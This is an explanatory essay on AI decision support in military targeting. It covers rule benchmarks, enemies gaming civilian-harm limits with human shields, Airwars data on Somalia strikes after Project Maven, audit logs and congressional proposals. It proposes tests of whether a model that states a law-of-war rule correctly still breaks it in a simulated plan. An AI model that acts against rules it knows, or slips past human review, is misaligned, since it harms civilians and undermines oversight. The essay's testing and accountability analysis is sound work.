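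Applying a rule in a plan is probably harder for a model than answering an exam question about it. An exam question makes clear that a rule is at stake, and often which one. In a plan, the model has to recognise that the rule applies, while its instructions emphasise winning and the log of the last ten turns is full of enemy attacks. It also has to make many correct judgements in a row. If a plan involves 20 judgements and the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently, it gets all 20 right only 36 per cent of the time. Johns and colleagues similarly treat their own test as evidence of competence on structured questions, not of readiness for autonomous use.

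A more informative test would combine the two methods. Testers would first ask the model whether it may strike a refugee camp, then place it in a simulated war where striking the camp wins a battle. They would report how often a model that answered correctly struck the camp anyway, which neither benchmark measures.

Armed forces would also have to test the whole system, with the rule checker and the human reviewer in place. A checker would stop every strike on a target labelled "refugee camp", so the benchmark figures overstate the danger from a planner behind a good checker. But combining parts can also create new errors. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, describes targeting systems as chains of algorithms, each with its own flaws, that feed into one another. If three stages are each right 90 per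 cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time, and the second stage processes the first one's mistakes as if they were correct.

### When the adversary knows the limit

The tests so far have not included an enemy who studies the system. At the radar site, the formula gives an estimate of 5 for 20 people in the exposed rooms. If the enemy knows the limit is 10, it can move another 24 people into those rooms, which raises the estimate to 11 and makes the system rule out the attack. The enemy can also exploit a prohibition by putting a headquarters under a hospital.

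Penalties are harder to exploit when the target is valuable. At 10 points per casualty, 11 expected casualties outweigh a target worth 100 points, but it takes more than 30 to outweigh one worth 300. The higher threshold also means that more people die when the attack goes ahead, so it is a doubtful improvement.

International law forbids the use of human shields. Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions adds that one side's violation does not release the other from its duties towards civilians. The American instruction of 2015 on collateral damage likewise requires analysts to normally count involuntary and unwitting shields in the casualty estimate. But the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, published the same year, listed human shields among the people whose deaths would not make an attack disproportionate, until a revision in December 2016 dropped that view.

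The instruction can be read as allowing different treatment for volunteers. Camera footage can't show whether someone on a roof volunteered, and children can't volunteer, so a program should count everyone as an involuntary shield unless a person has established otherwise.

Some commanders would prefer not to count human shields as a civilian cost, because they think counting them rewards the enemy for taking hostages. An enemy who gains nothing from shields does have less reason to use them. But the enemy may also gain from the shields' deaths, if these cause outrage in the attacker's country or lead one of its allies to close its airfields. The enemy would then keep the shields in place, and the attacks would kill them.

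Designers can instead make the limit harder to exploit:

| Kind of limit | What the enemy can do | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and public | Place just enough civilians beside each target | Every attack |
| Fixed and secret | Infer the limit from which sites get hit | Every attack, with access to secret files |
| Varied at random | Place more civilians, to be sure | The range, but hardly any single decision |
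| Threshold for referral | Delay an attack, without being sure of preventing it | Who approved which attack, and why |

A force may keep its limit on civilian harm secret, but if it strikes every site with a few civilians nearby and spares every site with many, the enemy will know roughly what the limit is within a few weeks. The force's own public may still not know it.

Varying the limit at random could make things worse. If a computer draws a new limit between 5 and 15 each day, an enemy who wants to be sure of blocking a strike has to raise the estimate to 16. At the radar site, that takes 64 people in the exposed rooms, compared with 44 under a fixed limit of 10. Those people's survival would also depend on a random draw, which no officer could defend to their families.

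The referral threshold seems the best of the four. An enemy who pushes the estimate to 11 gains some delay, but a senior officer may still approve the attack or wait until the people in the headquarters leave. This is another reason to treat the old cut-off values as a rule about who decides. Referral has the weaknesses described earlier, above all that senior officers may approve everything, and it is of little use against a target that will be gone in five minutes.

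A red team (people who play the enemy) can learn the system's limits and try to protect a headquarters in a simulation. The testers then count how many simulated civilians the red team moved into danger and how often this protected the headquarters. If a new limit leads the red team to surround every command post with families, the designers should find out before the system is used in a war.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Project Maven

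Simulations can't settle whether a system in use raises or lowers civilian harm. The most direct attempt to find out is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which the British monitoring group Airwars published on 18 November 2026. It compares alleged American strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven reached an airbase there in December 2017. Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven Smart System, used computer vision in its first years to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. The Intercept co-published the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The figures below come from a summary of that version, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The third row is calculated by division.

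| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths come from the extra strikes and 19 from the higher toll per strike. The change in the last row is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap of about that size one time in four if each strike counts as an independent case.

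The software may still have contributed to more deaths, because Maven was meant to find more targets faster, and a tool that more than doubles the number of strikes without changing the harm per strike increases the total harm. A limit on the harm from each attack would not prevent that increase, which is the case for limiting the running total.

But the comparison can't show that Maven caused the increase, and Shabibi doesn't claim that it does. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could explain the whole increase. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes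 a larger investigation of 884 air operations, also based on Airwars data. That investigation linked civilian casualties to the rules on approval and accepted harm, and to attacks at night.

The date the software arrived is also a poor guide to its use. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it helpful at times, though more than half of its detections were wrong. Information about which strikes it contributed to is secret. The software was therefore probably switched off for some unknown part of the two years counted as "after".

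During the raid on the Islamic State's leader in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A farm worker named Barakat later told NPR that he had lost an arm and that the two friends with him had died. The military rejected his claim. By contrast, Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who believes that better AI would have saved the ten civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021, which Maven had not supported. AI could plausibly increase or reduce civilian harm, and these individual cases don't show its net effect.

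The number of deaths is also disputed. Airwars compiles its figures from official statements, Somali news reports, photographs, videos and social media, according to The War Horse. It counts only documented cases, so it may miss deaths in places reporters can't reach, and some local reports may be wrong. Official counts are far lower and have changed. The Intercept (2019) reported that US Africa Command announced in April 2018 that a strike near El Buur had killed no civilians, then admitted a year later that it had killed a woman and a child. In early 2020 the command acknowledged no civilian casualties for 2019, although its own internal documents listed seven reports of at least 18 dead or wounded in the first half of that year, according to The Intercept (2020). The command later accepted that a strike in February 2019 had killed a man and a baby.

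Those official numbers would give 0 deaths before Maven and 4 after it. Nobody could draw a conclusion from that, and outside checks are getting harder. Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025, according to *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). According to *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* (UA.News), Jamaame residents reported that strikes in November 2025 had killed 10 to 12 civilians. The command found that the information did not meet its standard of proof and did not say whether it had interviewed any witnesses.

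Bot Mutiny notes that the published article contains no response from the Pentagon. Palantir answered that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but offered no figures. Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

The Pentagon could produce such evidence. It knows which strikes used the software, so it could compare them with strikes made without it in the same months and under the same rules. Better still, it could introduce the next version at different bases in random order, a few months apart, and compare the bases. If harm decreased wherever the software arrived, critics would have to take that result seriously.

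### What a reviewer needs on record

That comparison requires the force to know when it used AI, and it may not. In February 2024 American aircraft struck targets in Iraq, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that Maven had helped identify them. Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been used in those strikes, according to The Independent's *We want to use it for everything* (2026). The military first said in late 2024 that the attack had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, and a Pentagon report in July 2025 confirmed the death of one man, as Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* recounts. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A designer who adjusts casualty estimates based on results would have waited months for a first figure and 17 months for the confirmed one.

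For each attack, a useful log would hold:

- the limit, the penalty weight, the cap on target values and the running total at that moment
- the versions of the software, the rules and the no-strike list, with the date of every record about the target
- the options that the system discarded and the reason, as well as those that it showed
- who approved the attack, how long they took, and any override with the reason for it
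- what people later learned about the casualties.

A separate log would record every change to the values, who made it and who authorised it. If someone halves the penalty and estimated casualties double within days, a reviewer can then link the increase to the change. The reviewer can also use the stored versions to rerun the planning for an attack and see whether the system would have proposed it under the old value.

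Overrides show whether a limit actually constrains officers' decisions. If officers overrode 60 of the system's 70 refusals in a month, the limit is too strict or the officers are ignoring it, and the reasons they gave should show which. It may be just as worrying if they rejected none of the system's proposals that month. Kraus quotes an officer describing the rapid rhythm of agreeing with Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Supervisors can measure how often reviewers catch errors by adding a few targets they know to be wrong to the proposals, with a block that keeps any weapon from firing at them. If reviewers reject 4 out of 20, they catch about a fifth of such errors.

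The force that fights the war would keep these logs, so someone else needs a way to tell whether it has altered them. One method is for the force to send an outside body, such as the Pentagon's inspector general, a short code computed from each day's log. Any later change to the log would produce a different code, so the inspector general could detect tampering without holding the secrets in it. Inspectors and members of Congress with clearances could then read the logs, and the public could get totals after a delay.

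### Proposals in Congress and elsewhere

Casualty counts, such as those in the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, don't by themselves show which software was involved. In 2026 Democratic lawmakers asked the Pentagon what part AI had played in choosing targets in Iran, whether people reviewed its work, and whether Maven had identified the school in Minab as a target, according to TechFinitive's *Is the military’s use of AI to blame for civilian casualties*. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) still proposed questions about AI in targeting for members to ask.

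Both chambers of Congress have taken up legislation on military AI as part of the annual defence policy act for fiscal year 2027. The House Armed Services Committee's version would make the Pentagon extend its AI policy to systems that support or materially influence planning, target development, weapon selection and recommendations to attack. Rules written for autonomous weapons can miss tools that only recommend targets. The definition under discussion at the United Nations in November has the same gap. It covered only systems that both select and strike a target, so a treaty based on it would exclude Maven. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) welcomed the steps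 in Congress but found that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians.

Hudson wants Congress to go further with what he calls a civilian stop rule. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the system in comparable missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approvals, and the government would have to publicly explain the system's role. He borrows the idea from software companies, which stop releasing new features when a service's failures exceed an agreed limit. The International Committee of the Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability or legality.

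An enemy could trigger the rule by inventing casualties or ensuring that some occur. A suspension could also remove the tool that would have caught the next error. The first problem is manageable if an independent body judges the evidence quickly and the suspension covers only one kind of mission. The second matters only if the tool reduces errors, which nobody can determine without the records described above. A commander who must keep using the system could sign an override, which would be logged.

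None of this was law as of 17 November. Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final defence act, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain. Republicans were trying to finish it before Democrats, who have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, take over both chambers.
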